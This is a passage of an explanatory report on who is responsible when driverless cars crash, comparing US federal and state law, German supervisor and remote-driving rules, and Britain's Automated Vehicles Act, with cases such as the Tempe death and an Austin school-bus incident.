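Robert Sparrow, who made the case against killer robots, argued with Mark Howard in *When Human Beings Are Like Drunk Robots* (2017) that selling driverless cars is unethical as long as they are more dangerous than human drivers. Once driverless cars pose less risk to other people, they argued, it should be illegal for humans to drive, because a human driver would then be the moral equivalent of a drunk robot. They also expected systems that depend on human supervision to be dangerous when ordinary people use them.

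This doesn't contradict his argument about weapons, since a car isn't meant to kill anyone and today's cars don't choose their own aims. But it shows that someone can take responsibility gaps very seriously and still want people kept away from the controls. His argument for keeping them away depends on the car being safer. If the car is safer in emergencies, handing a split-second decision to a slower and less reliable human puts the cyclist and the pedestrian at greater risk just to have someone to blame. If the car is worse, Sparrow and Howard say it shouldn't be on sale, and adding an operator with one second to decide wouldn't change that.

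### The German Ethics Commission's rules

In 2017, a commission set up by the German transport ministry tried to turn these arguments into policy. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of Germany's constitutional court, chaired the commission, whose 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers and people from the car industry. *Automated and Connected Driving* (Ethics Commission, 2017) contains 20 rules, several of which directly concern the cyclist and the pedestrian.

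The commission held that a genuine choice between one human life and another depends too much on the particular situation to be fully standardised, or programmed in a way that is beyond ethical question. Its reasoning resembles Lin's. A human driver who kills one person to save others acts unlawfully but isn't necessarily culpable. A court can reach that judgement afterwards, when it knows the circumstances, but an engineer can't easily turn it into a general instruction beforehand.

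The commission's other requirements weaken the case this seems to make for asking a human. It wanted manufacturers to design their cars so that they practically never need to hand control abruptly to the driver in an emergency, and it required the car to reach a safe state then without human help. The commission was considering a driver inside the car, but the objection to an abrupt handover is stronger for a remote operator, who also has to wait for the picture to arrive.

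The commission trusted neither the programmer nor a startled human to resolve a dilemma properly. Its rules are consistent because they focus mostly on preventing dilemmas. Cars should drive defensively enough that critical situations don't arise. If one does, the car should act by itself, and should damage property or hurt an animal if that spares a person. The commission also recommended that an independent public body study crashes and draw lessons from them, which would let people improve the rules over time without claiming to have perfected them in advance.

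The commission strictly prohibited any distinction by personal features such as age, sex or physical condition when harm to people is unavoidable. That rules out choosing between Lin's girl and grandmother by age, and probably any rule that aims the car at the person with the stronger body. The commission also forbade setting victims off against one another, but said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. The likeliest way to reconcile these statements is that engineers may build cars that hurt fewer people overall when nobody knows who those people will be, but may not have a car sacrifice an identified person to save more people. The commission added that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who have no part in them, so the car couldn't save the cyclist by mounting the pavement and hitting someone at a bus stop.

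The commission's rules don't settle whether the car should go left or right when there is one person on each side, since they exclude most of the features by which anyone might choose between them. This is a real weakness if the rules are meant as instructions, because a car whose brakes have failed will hit someone whether or not its engineers have found an answer that is beyond question. The engineers would have to use a neutral rule, such as hitting as slowly as possible or staying on course. An operator would be no better able to choose, because the commission's objections to choosing by age or strength would apply to her reasons too.

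The commission expected accountability to move from the motorist to the manufacturers and operators of the technology, and to the public bodies that decide on infrastructure, policy and law. Its rules were only recommendations, but Germany has since written some of them into law.

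## United States law: can software be the driver?

In November 2015, Chris Urmson, the head of Google's self-driving car project (later Waymo), wrote to NHTSA to ask how Google could certify a car with no steering wheel or pedals. American carmakers don't need the government's approval before they sell a model. They certify that it meets the federal safety standards, and NHTSA tests cars and investigates defects afterwards. But many of the standards concern things that the driver must be able to see or reach, and federal regulations define the driver as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering control, which Google's car didn't have.

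Google suggested that NHTSA could ignore the rules that mention a driver, treat the self-driving system as the driver, or treat the left front seat as the driver's position regardless of who sat there. In its February reply, NHTSA (2016) chose to treat the self-driving system as the driver. None of the occupants could steer, so the agency thought it more reasonable to call the driver "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving".

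Google didn't want its passengers to have any controls, because they might try to override the system and make things worse. Urmson added that automated systems "react faster than human-driven cars", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Rules Key to Driverless Car Future* (2016). This speed argument concerns people inside the car, and NHTSA's reading of "driver" didn't depend on it. The Transportation Secretary, Anthony Foxx, said manufacturers still had to prove their cars met the federal standards.

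The new reading solved few of Google's practical problems. The brake standard required a foot control, so a car braked by software would still have failed. For rear visibility, the agency agreed that the car could send the view behind it to the software instead of showing it in a mirror. But the agency had no test for whether the software could see as well as a person with a mirror, so it couldn't accept Google's claim that the car complied. On these and many other points, it told Google to ask for an exemption while it considered changing the rules.

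The letter covered only the design Google had described, in which the system alone controlled the car. It didn't address liability for crashes or the role of a remote person who advises or steers the car. NHTSA identified the system as the driver and, in the same paragraph, called it "an item of motor vehicle equipment", the legal category that also covers brakes and headlamps.

### Standards for cars without controls

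In February 2026, federal regulations still defined the driver as the person behind the steering control, according to a copy kept by CustomsMobile. NHTSA has mostly kept that definition and changed other rules instead. Its *Occupant Protection for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2022) adapted the crash-protection standards to cars without manual controls. It also defined "manually operated driving controls", so NHTSA can set different requirements for cars with and without them and doesn't have to decide who the driver is.

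NHTSA's 2026 proposals use the same method. In March, *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) proposed dropping the gear display requirement for cars without manual controls, since the display is meant to stop a human from picking the wrong gear. National Law Review reports that an April proposal would let these cars carry on the left a label that must now go on the "driver's side".

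The June proposal on brakes matters more for handovers. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that a car without manual controls would no longer need a brake pedal, but its onboard systems would have to control the braking. A car that could brake only on a signal from outside would not comply. The proposal apparently doesn't forbid adding a remote stop command to the car's own braking.

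The braking standard also doesn't limit how long the car may take to decide. For a car with a brake pedal, NHTSA measures stopping distance from the moment someone presses the pedal. For a driverless car, it would measure from the moment the system sends the electronic command to brake. A car that waited for a remote operator before sending that command could still pass, however far it travelled while waiting. This is reasonable for a test of brakes, but it means the standard doesn't cover the delay that the speed argument is about.

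NHTSA may eventually set minimum performance standards for the competence of automated driving systems. The U.S. Department of Transportation published its national strategy for 2026 to 2030, *America Leads* (2026), on 3 September. Fischer (2026), in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*, explains that the strategy creates no binding duties, but that NHTSA is preparing an early notice on the standards. The agency also plans new voluntary guidance on remote operations, its first update since 2017. Fischer's law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), reports that NHTSA has opened a public docket for the guidance, covering remote assistance and what companies should do after a crash.

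In June the agency dropped AV STEP, a voluntary programme it had proposed in January 2025. Companies would have reported on their cars and disclosed information to the public in return for possible exemptions from the standards. NHTSA concluded that few companies would join. Industry groups had complained about the paperwork, while the National Safety Council had wanted the programme to be compulsory.

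Federal law doesn't address whether a car may wait for a remote operator in an emergency. The September strategy keeps the existing division of work, in which NHTSA regulates the vehicle and the states regulate licensing, registration and traffic offences.

### Three meanings of "the software did it"

Someone who hears that American law treats software as a driver might conclude that software can be guilty of a crime, or at least owe a victim money. The law keeps these matters apart:

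| Legal status | What it decides | Who has it when a robotaxi drives itself |
|---|---|---|
| Driver, for vehicle standards | What equipment the car needs, and whom the equipment must serve | The software, in the 2016 letter |
| Operator, for traffic law | Whose driving obeys or breaks the rules of the road | The software in Texas and Arizona; a person in California |
| Legal person | Who can own property, owe money and face punishment | The company and its staff |

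A legal person doesn't have to be human. Companies can own property, sign contracts and pay fines, mostly for practical reasons. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, among several options, eventually giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause. The Commission did not take up the idea.

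Treating the software as a legal person would give a victim one obvious defendant, so she wouldn't need to find out which engineer or supplier had made the mistake. But a defendant is useful only if it has money. Suppose a robotaxi's software were a legal person with $1 million in assets, and it injured a cyclist who needed $5 million for lifelong care. If she could sue only the software, she would be $4 million short, and the company that built it could cheaply limit its losses. If she could also sue the company, she would have little need to sue the software.

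Lawmakers could require the software to carry insurance, but they can just as easily require it from whoever runs the car. Punishing the software would work no better, because a fine would come out of money the company had supplied, so only people at the company would have a reason to change their behaviour.

Some states, including Idaho and Utah, have laws against recognising artificial intelligence as a legal person. Those laws don't prevent a state from calling software the operator of a car, because an operator in this sense doesn't own or owe anything.

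### The software drives, and the company gets the ticket

Texas has the clearest version of this arrangement. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, which took effect in September 2025, makes an automated driving system the operator of the vehicle while the system is engaged, "including for purposes of assessing compliance" with traffic law. Police must address any citation to the vehicle's owner or, if the car runs under a state authorisation, to the company that holds the authorisation.

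According to FindLaw's *Operator of Automated Motor Vehicle*, the earlier Texas rule treated the owner of the driving system as the operator, "solely" for traffic law, and treated the system itself as licensed. The 2025 Act made the software the operator instead, but the company that owns it still receives the traffic tickets.

Arizona's statute similarly treats an engaged driving system as the driver under traffic law. Before running cars without a human driver, a company must acknowledge in writing that it may receive the citation if a car breaks the rules.

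Under California law, the operator is the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who caused the self-driving technology to engage. This made traffic tickets awkward, because when a robotaxi runs a red light, police have nobody in the car to ticket. Local News Matters reports that a newer law, AB 1777, lets police issue formal notices for alleged violations by self-driving cars from 2026. The notice goes to the manufacturer. It reports a violation but carries no automatic fine, so the company answers more to its regulator than to a traffic court.

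A ticket is unlikely to change the behaviour of a company that gives hundreds of thousands of rides a week. Texas has a stronger sanction, because a commercial service without human drivers needs an authorisation from the Department of Motor Vehicles. Running one without it is a crime, each day is a separate offence, and a company can be convicted. The department can also suspend an authorisation, and can do so immediately if the company doesn't keep its documents up to date or ignores a request for them. To suspend one on safety grounds, it must decide that a car is not in safe operational condition and endangers the public, which means that its operation has caused or is likely to cause serious bodily injury.

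Under the safety procedure, the department first sends the company a notice with its evidence and allows a reasonable time for repairs. If the company fixes the problem and certifies how it did so, the matter ends. Otherwise the department imposes the suspension or restriction, and the company can ask for a review and then a hearing. If the hearing doesn't take place within 60 days of the department's final determination, the company automatically gets its authorisation back.

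### When a remote person takes the wheel

The Texas Act has few provisions on remote staff. A company must tell the emergency services how to reach a "fleet support specialist" while its driverless cars are running, but the Act has no rules on the specialist's licence, location or training. After a crash, "the automated motor vehicle" or a person acting for it must perform the duties that Texas imposes on drivers. An empty car can't do much for an injured person, so a remote worker will probably have to perform some of these duties.

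The Act defines a "human driver" as a natural person *in* the vehicle who controls all or part of the driving, so neither a remote assistant nor a remote operator with a steering wheel qualifies. When a Tesla employee remotely drives one of the company's cars out of an alley, the automated driving system is presumably not engaged, so it doesn't count as the operator either. The company is cited under the Act only for violations that occur while the system is engaged. Texas would have to apply its ordinary traffic rules about whoever is driving instead, which could make the remote employee the offender.

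In Tempe, Rafaela Vasquez switched the software off by steering 0.02 seconds before the impact. Under a literal reading of a rule that makes the software the operator only while it is engaged, it would have stopped being the operator at that instant. A sensible court would ask who was driving when the mistake happened, but a company that handed emergencies to remote drivers could at least argue that its software had stopped being the operator just before each crash. A legislature could remove that argument by treating the system as the operator for a fixed number of seconds after a handover.

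### Suing over bad driving

A traffic citation doesn't compensate an injured person, who usually has to bring a civil claim. American law has two main kinds. In a *negligence* claim, the victim must show that someone's failure to take reasonable care caused the injury. In a *product liability* claim, the victim must show that the product was defective, for instance because its design was unreasonably dangerous.

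The difference is large in practice. Suppose a car changes lanes into a motorcyclist. If a human was driving, the motorcyclist needs to show that the driver didn't make sure the lane was clear, and a witness or dashcam footage may be enough. If software was driving and he must prove a defect, he may have to find out why the software changed lanes and show that a better design was feasible. That takes expert witnesses and access to the company's data, which can cost more than he could recover for a modest injury.

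Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist in San Francisco, sued General Motors in January 2018 over a collision with one of its self-driving Chevrolet Bolts. His negligence claim in *Nilsson v. General Motors* alleged that the car itself had driven negligently. The two sides settled, so no court decided whether a car can be negligent. The case is mostly useful as an example of how a lawyer might frame such a claim.

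William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman have proposed making that kind of claim a settled part of the law. Under their proposal, the law would recognise a "computer driver" that owes other road users the same duty of care as a human driver. If the computer driver did something that would be negligent in a human, the manufacturer would be responsible. The victim would have to show how the car drove, but wouldn't need to explain its code.

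A court would use the term "computer driver" only to identify which conduct to examine and what to compare it with. The computer driver would not be a legal person. It would have no money, and nobody would sue it. The manufacturer would pay any damages.

Under Widen and Koopman's human standard, the woman hit in San Francisco in 2023 would have a simple claim about being dragged, because an alert driver would have investigated before driving on. A claim about the first impact would be harder, because the computer driver's braking may not count as negligent if Exponent was right that a human driver would probably have hit her too. She could still win a product liability claim if her lawyers showed that a safer braking design was practical.

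A human standard can be too lenient where software could do much better than people, especially in split-second decisions. Courts in some states tell juries to make allowances for a driver who faced a sudden emergency, because people panic and react slowly. It would be strange to extend that allowance to software, which doesn't panic. The obvious remedy is to let victims bring claims in both negligence and product liability. Manufacturers would then face two standards for one crash, as companies that sell ordinary products already do.

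A computer-driver rule would also discourage handovers in emergencies. A reasonable human driver who sees a child run into the road brakes without consulting anyone first. If a car waits for a remote operator when its own brakes could have prevented the injury, the wait looks negligent, and the manufacturer would pay damages even if the operator then gave a good answer.

If the remote agent makes the mistake, the victim can usually still recover damages from the company, because American law ordinarily makes employers liable for harm that their employees negligently cause in the course of their work. The victim could in theory sue the agent too, but the agent probably couldn't pay much. If the agent works for an independent contractor, the claim is more complicated, because a company is generally less liable for the mistakes of a contractor's staff than for those of its own. Widen and Koopman's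 rule would avoid part of that dispute by making the manufacturer responsible for what the car did, regardless of who advised it.

### California's new rules for remote drivers

California has begun to regulate remote operators directly. Senator Dave Cortese's SB 1246 became law on 30 September 2026, according to GovBuddy (2026), a bill-tracking service. Remote drivers must be based in the United States and hold a US driver's licence, according to *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary from his office that predates the governor's signature. A digest published by CalMatters describes a pre-enactment version with a stricter rule. It required a licence valid in California and of the right class, so someone driving a lorry remotely would need a lorry driver's licence.

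These requirements do not seem to cover remote assistants. An early version of the bill would have applied the same rules to remote drivers and assistants, and Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that the two jobs are vastly different. The later summaries mention licence and location rules only for remote drivers. If that is how the final law works, Waymo can keep using agents in the Philippines to advise its cars in California.

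The effect of California's rule depends on who counts as a remote driver. The British Standards Institution includes anyone who watches a car in order to intervene in an emergency, even if they only have a stop button. If California used the same definition, a company that wanted people to handle split-second decisions would have to employ licensed drivers in the United States. If the term covered only people who steer, the company could base its emergency watchers anywhere.

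The digest also describes a duty to maintain enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions that may run at once. That capacity would help in an event like the San Francisco power cut of December 2025.

Enforcement is civil. In the March version of the bill, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) analysed, a violation carried financial penalties but was not a crime.

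Reason Foundation's wider complaint was that the bill prescribed fixed criteria instead of setting performance standards. The complaint has some merit, because a driving licence doesn't show that someone can read a school bus's signals through a camera. A performance standard might cap the share of wrong answers that a company's agents give. But a regulator would need the companies' error rates to write or enforce that standard, and the companies have not published them. A regulator could easily check where agents work and whether they hold a licence.

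Cortese mainly wanted police, firefighters and paramedics to have a direct line to a person who can act after a driverless car crashes or blocks an emergency lane. A remote person can do that job well, and the law doesn't require companies to give that person any say in whether the car brakes.

### The Austin school bus under Texas law

On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus with its stop arms out, after a remote agent in Michigan had wrongly told the car that the bus had no active signals. The 2025 Act was already in force, but nobody had to comply with the amended rules until 90 days after the state agencies' own rules took effect. The agencies had until 1 December to adopt those rules, and even if they took effect that day, the 90 days would have run until 1 March. Reyes Law, a law firm, gives 28 May 2026 as the date from which commercial services needed an authorisation.

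It isn't clear whether the delay also applied to the sentence that makes the software the operator, because that sentence is a definition and doesn't require anyone to do anything. If the new wording applied, the driving system was the operator and broke the rule. If the old wording still applied, the operator was the system's owner, Waymo, and Waymo broke the rule.

Waymo would get the citation under either wording, as long as it owns both the car and the software. The old wording made the owner of the software answerable. Under the new wording, the ticket would go to the owner of the car, because Waymo presumably had no authorisation yet.

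The agent's answer doesn't change this. The agent wasn't in the car and so was not a human driver under the Act, and the software kept steering and braking after it received the answer. If a human driver asked a passenger whether the bus's lights were flashing and drove on after hearing "No", the driver would still get the ticket for passing the bus illegally, even though the passenger made the mistake.

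The answer would matter much more if the car had hit a child. The family's lawyers could then argue that the agent was negligent and that Waymo is liable for that negligence. They could also bring a product liability claim, arguing that a safer design would have kept the car still while a stop arm was out, whatever an agent said. For the negligence claim, they would want to know what the agent saw and for how long. For the product liability claim, they would want to know why the software accepted the agent's answer. Under Widen and Koopman's rule, they wouldn't have to answer either question, because a careful human driver doesn't pass a school bus that is loading children.

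Texas may have moved closer to that rule in 2025. Its old statute treated the software's owner as the operator "solely" for traffic law. The 2025 Act dropped "solely" and made the system itself the operator for purposes "including" traffic law. A lawyer could argue that the system is therefore also the operator in a claim for damages, and that its driving should meet a human driver's standard. The argument is plausible but incomplete, because the Act names the company as the recipient of citations but doesn't assign liability for damages caused by the operator's carelessness.

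The state could not have suspended Waymo's service under the new procedure in January, because there was no authorisation to suspend. If the same thing happened today, the department would have to show that passing the bus was likely to cause serious injury. It could argue this when children are boarding, but the case would be harder to make when nobody was hurt. The Act would let Waymo respond by changing its "operational measures" as well as its software, so Waymo might be able to keep its authorisation by asking its agents better questions or having a second agent check the answer.

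The Austin school district had less power than the state because Texas law bars political subdivisions from regulating the operation of automated vehicles. When Waymo refused to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, the district probably could do little more than ask again.

The agent's part in the incident could matter at the federal level. Fischer notes that a traffic violation by an automated vehicle can also be evidence of a safety defect, which NHTSA can make a company fix. A wrong answer from a person in Michigan isn't obviously a defect in a car in Texas, but software that lets one wrong answer send the car past an extended stop arm more plausibly is one.

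The agent could have been prosecuted if a child had died. The Texas Act doesn't protect remote staff, and general criminal law applies to people who aren't driving. Arizona prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, an offence that doesn't require the accused to be the driver. A case against a remote agent would probably be harder to prove, because the prosecutor would have to show that the signals were visible on the agent's screen and that missing them was far worse than an ordinary mistake.

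## Germany and Britain: laws that say who answers for the car

Texas treats the software as the operator of a driverless car. Under German law, such a car has no driver. It drives itself, and a person outside it makes a few decisions, none of which is needed within a second or two.

In 2021 the German parliament added sections 1d to 1l to the Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1909). They apply to vehicles that can drive without a human driver in an approved *operating area*, a specified set of public roads. The official explanation of the law gave shuttle buses and goods vehicles as examples, according to the Library of Congress (2021). A company needs approval for the vehicle's design and its operating area, and must register each vehicle in the ordinary way.

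Under the Act, the person outside the car is the *technical supervisor*, who must be a natural person, not a company or another computer. The supervisor can switch off the self-driving function and authorise a particular manoeuvre, but can't steer. *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport, 2024), a ministry presentation, lists "no driver" and "no remote driving" among the principles of the 2021 law.

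The supervisor doesn't have to watch the car either, because the Act requires equipment that copes without permanent monitoring. *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service, describes the role slightly differently, as someone who monitors the car from outside and can switch it off in an emergency. By the wording of the Act, the job is closer to that of Waymo's agents, who wait for a request, than to that of Rafaela Vasquez in Tempe. The exception is test vehicles, which someone has to monitor constantly. If the test vehicle is designed to be driverless, the supervisor has to be on site.

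### Asking before breaking a traffic rule

The supervisor's main job begins when the car could continue only by breaking traffic law. Suppose a removal van blocks the lane, and the only way past it crosses a solid white line. The Act then requires this sequence:

1. The car brings itself to a minimal risk condition. It stops in the safest place it can and switches on its hazard lights.
2. The car proposes one or more manoeuvres to the supervisor and sends the data needed to judge them.
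3. The supervisor assesses the proposal and decides whether to release it.
4. If the supervisor releases it, the car carries out the manoeuvre by itself.

Software decides how to brake for a child, but a human supervisor decides whether the car may cross a white line. That second decision can wait while the car stands still, and it takes judgement to tell whether an exception to a rule is reasonable.

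The supervisor must approve the manoeuvre as soon as the car signals for approval, but only if the data are good enough to assess the situation and the manoeuvre wouldn't endanger traffic. A supervisor who can't see whether anyone is coming therefore doesn't have to approve it. A similar rule would have suited the San Francisco crash.

When something else, such as a confusing layout of traffic cones, leaves the car unable to choose a manoeuvre, the supervisor may specify one instead of approving the car's proposal. The car must request the instruction early enough, and it still does the steering and braking. It must also check the instruction and stop safely instead if the manoeuvre would endanger anyone, although it can do this only if it detects the danger.

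When the supervisor or a passenger switches the car off, it must bring itself to a minimal risk condition. The software still decides where to stop and how hard to brake, so the switch isn't an emergency brake. The supervisor must switch the car off without delay when the car signals that this is necessary, and the Act requires the car to give that signal with enough time to spare.

The car must also stop if it loses its radio link or detects unauthorised access to it. The supervisor needn't be watching but must be reachable. Under these rules, a network failure across a city could stop every driverless car at about the same time. The cars would stop as safely as they could, but they might still obstruct ambulances, and no supervisor could release them until the network came back.

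### When the car cannot avoid all harm

Germany's 2021 law requires every car it covers to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the car must damage one thing or another, the system has to consider how important each is and put human life first. It should therefore hit a parked car rather than a pedestrian. If it must endanger one person or another, it may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics.

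These requirements turn some of the German Ethics Commission's recommendations into law. Neither the requirements nor the recommendations specify which of two people a car with failed brakes should avoid.

The wording also leaves open whether a car may endanger one person to spare two, since the number of people isn't a personal characteristic of any of them. The ban on weighing people concerns dangers to life, so read literally, it doesn't cover a choice between breaking one person's leg and breaking another's. It is also unclear whether a cyclist's helmet counts as a personal characteristic.

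Under the Act, the car's equipment must meet these requirements, and the supervisor has no part in the choice. German lawmakers therefore accepted a rule written in advance, even for a choice between two lives. The manufacturer must make a binding declaration that its car meets the requirements, so investigators have a company to question after a death.

### Who pays, and who else is responsible

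Under German law, the first claim for damages is against the car's *keeper*, usually the person or company that runs it. The keeper is liable for harm caused by the car's operation even if nobody was careless. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages explain that the only general exception is *force majeure*, an extraordinary event from outside, and that technical defects and software errors normally don't qualify.

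A cyclist knocked down by a driverless shuttle can claim without showing why the software turned the shuttle left. She can also claim directly from the keeper's insurer. This spares her the expense of an American-style product liability claim.

The technical supervisor's liability is narrower than an ordinary driver's. The law presumes that a driver was at fault unless he proves that he took proper care. For a supervisor to be liable, the injured person must show that the supervisor carelessly or deliberately broke one of the duties in the Act, for example by approving a manoeuvre without noticing an approaching motorcycle clearly visible on the screen.

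This goes some way towards preventing a moral crumple zone. If the car never sent the supervisor a request about a child in the road, the supervisor has broken no duty and wouldn't become liable merely for being the only human connected to the car. The keeper has to make sure somebody performs the supervisor's tasks, so a company that left one supervisor with hundreds of cars can't blame everything on that employee.

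Manufacturers must also assess the risks of the vehicle, protect its electronics against attack, prove that the radio link is secure enough, and offer training to the people who run the car. They can be liable for a defective product. An insurer can pay the cyclist first and then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages regard dividing responsibility between insurers and manufacturers as the biggest unsettled legal challenge.

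German criminal law applies to people, not companies, so to punish anyone, a prosecutor would have to find a supervisor, engineer or manager who had been criminally careless. There may be no such person, even when the victim has received full compensation.

The Act also requires records that help people find out what happened. The keeper has to store the times at which a supervisor approved manoeuvres, the connection's latency, and every command sent to the car from outside. The car has to save its data after a supervisor intervenes, and after accidents, near misses and unplanned swerves. The vehicle authority can demand these records and learn the supervisor's name and qualifications. An injured person can also obtain the data needed for a claim. In the United States, by contrast, seven companies refused to tell a senator how often their remote staff stepped in. The German records don't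 automatically become public, but the authority may share anonymous data with universities and other public bodies for research.

Few cars have so far been driven under the German rules. The German parliament's research services (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages) call the country's liability law for automated driving one of the most modern, but report that by May 2026 neither Level 3 nor Level 4 cars had reached the roads in significant numbers. Mercedes-Benz and BMW had won approval for Level 3 systems but then announced they would drop them, citing high costs and weak demand. European type approval for Level 4 cars covered only small series of up to 1,500 vehicles a year, about half the size of Waymo's American fleet.

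### Remote driving as a temporary exception

The 2021 law ruled out remote driving, but a separate ordinance has allowed it since 1 December 2025. The ordinance, *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025), sets out exceptions to road traffic rules for remotely steered vehicles. According to *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*, a summary by the law firm CMS, the ordinance permits trials on public roads for five years and sets nationwide rules for approving them.

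Under the ordinance, the remote operator is the driver. Bird & Bird's *Germany*, another law firm's account, describes someone who sits in a control centre, watches the traffic live through cameras and sensors, and controls the vehicle over a wireless connection. heise online's *Remote-controlled cars allowed to drive on public roads* gives the example of Vay, a Berlin company that plans to have remote drivers deliver rental cars to customers' doors. The car needs no self-driving software because a human drives it for the whole trip.

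The ordinance defines the control station, the minimal risk condition and a "latency distance", presumably the distance the car covers while the signals travel. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels 4.2 metres during a combined video and command delay of 0.3 seconds. A remote driver would need to leave at least that much extra room to stop as safely as someone in the driver's seat.

German researchers had recommended that a remote driver be at least 21, hold a licence for the class of vehicle and have three years of driving experience. They also wanted a separate test of how well the person recognises important details on a screen.

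A remote driver and a technical supervisor could face quite different legal risks after a crash. Because the remote driver is a driver, the presumption of fault should apply, and she would have to prove that she had been careful. The supervisor would be liable only if the victim proved a breach of duty. This difference is reasonable as long as the remote driver has control of the car. It is harsh if a frozen video feed caused the crash, although she could use the connection records to defend herself.

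The ordinance allows a human to make split-second decisions remotely, despite the delay. But a remote driver has been watching the road since the start of the trip, so nobody has to hand control to her when a child appears in front of the car. If a company combined remote driving under the ordinance with a self-driving car, the 2021 law would still require the car to handle sudden hazards by itself whenever its software was driving.

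### A company behind every British car

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* first assigns responsibility to a company, whereas the German Act first assigns it to a keeper and a supervisor. Every authorised car in Britain must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, which is responsible for how the car drives itself. According to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, these entities are regulated, and drivers are immune from prosecution for what the car does in that mode.

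Some cars will be able to drive themselves for only part of a journey, and these need a *user-in-charge*, a person in the vehicle who could take control but isn't currently controlling it. Cars that can complete a journey without anyone on board who is able to drive, such as robotaxis, need a licensed *no-user-in-charge operator*. PACTS's *Welcoming the Automated Vehicles Act* (2024), a briefing by a council that advises parliament on transport safety, describes this operator as overseeing the parts of the journey that don't involve driving.

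A car's official approval must specify which arrangement applies. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, an overview by barristers, it must also specify how people switch the feature on and off, and where and in what circumstances the car can drive itself safely. An approval for motorways in daylight therefore wouldn't cover a city street at night.

Under the Act, a car counts as travelling autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. A company therefore couldn't get an unreliable car authorised by paying remote staff to watch it and stop it when necessary. Uber's test car in Tempe would not have qualified either, because it relied on Vasquez to watch the road.

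A user-in-charge can't be prosecuted for offences that arise from the way the car drives. If the car runs a red light while the user-in-charge reads a newspaper, the self-driving entity has to answer to the regulator. The user-in-charge is still responsible for other things, such as the car's roadworthiness. A remote employee can't be the user-in-charge, because the user-in-charge has to be in the vehicle.

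The car's insurer pays compensation under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The 2024 Act adds redress notices, which let the government order a company that breaks a regulatory requirement to put things right for road users who suffered loss or damage, or even "inconvenience" or "annoyance", as CMS points out. If a broken-down robotaxi blocked a driveway all morning, a notice could help the resident, for whom a lawsuit would hardly be worthwhile.

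### A demand to take over must leave enough time

A car with a user-in-charge can ask that person to take control, for instance before it leaves the motorway. The Act calls this a *transition demand*. PACTS defines it as a timed demand, which must give the person long enough to prepare and take control. In the meantime, the car must keep driving safely and the user-in-charge keeps the immunity, but they can lose it by ignoring the demand until the time runs out.

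The Act doesn't specify how many seconds a transition demand must give the occupant. Reviews of takeover experiments have found that a distracted driver needs seven to ten seconds, which suggests roughly what would be reasonable. A demand made one second before a crash couldn't meet the requirement, so the company couldn't use it to shift the blame to the occupant. The same would be true of Uber's alert in Tempe, which gave 0.2 seconds' warning, if it had been a transition demand.

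German law has a similar rule for Level 3 cars. The driver may look away from the road, and the car must give enough warning before it hands back control. But the person in the seat still counts as the driver while the system is steering, and so is presumed to be at fault in a claim for damages. The British immunity covers prosecution, not compensation, so a German driver isn't necessarily worse off overall, but British law is clearer about who was driving.

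### Remote driving in Britain, and the unfinished rules

The 2024 Act deals with cars that drive themselves. The government had asked the Law Commission of England and Wales, an official law reform body, whether existing law was adequate for cars that a person drives from a distance. The Commission's advice, *Remote Driving* (Law Commission, 2023), made 21 findings, according to *Law Commission advice on remote driving*, a summary by the BVRLA, a vehicle rental trade association.

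In the short term, the Law Commission wanted a new prohibition on driving a car remotely from beyond the driver's line of sight, according to *Remote driving*, its page on the project. The exceptions would be cars with a safety driver inside and companies with a special order from the government. To get an order, a company would submit a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that its service is safe. A company that delivers empty rental cars would need the order, because putting a safety driver in each car would remove most of the benefit of driving it remotely.

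For the longer term, the Commission proposed a licence for companies that run remote driving services. It also advised that a remote driver shouldn't be guilty of an offence because of something beyond their control, such as a lost connection, and that the company should be responsible instead. This is fairer than blaming the driver for a network failure, and it gives the company a reason to pay for a better connection. The Commission also wanted to prohibit driving British cars from abroad until there were international agreements on enforcement. That restriction concerns driving, so it wouldn't by itself stop an agent overseas from giving guidance to a car that drives itself.

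In late 2026 much of the British system was not yet in force. The sections on the user-in-charge didn't take effect when the Act became law, and the government has to fill in the licensing rules through further legislation. No occupant can rely on the immunity until ministers bring the relevant sections into force and authorise particular cars. A guide by Maílis Carrilho on the website Net Zero Compare, updated in September 2026, gives 2027 as the government's target for full implementation.

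### An international treaty that assumed a driver

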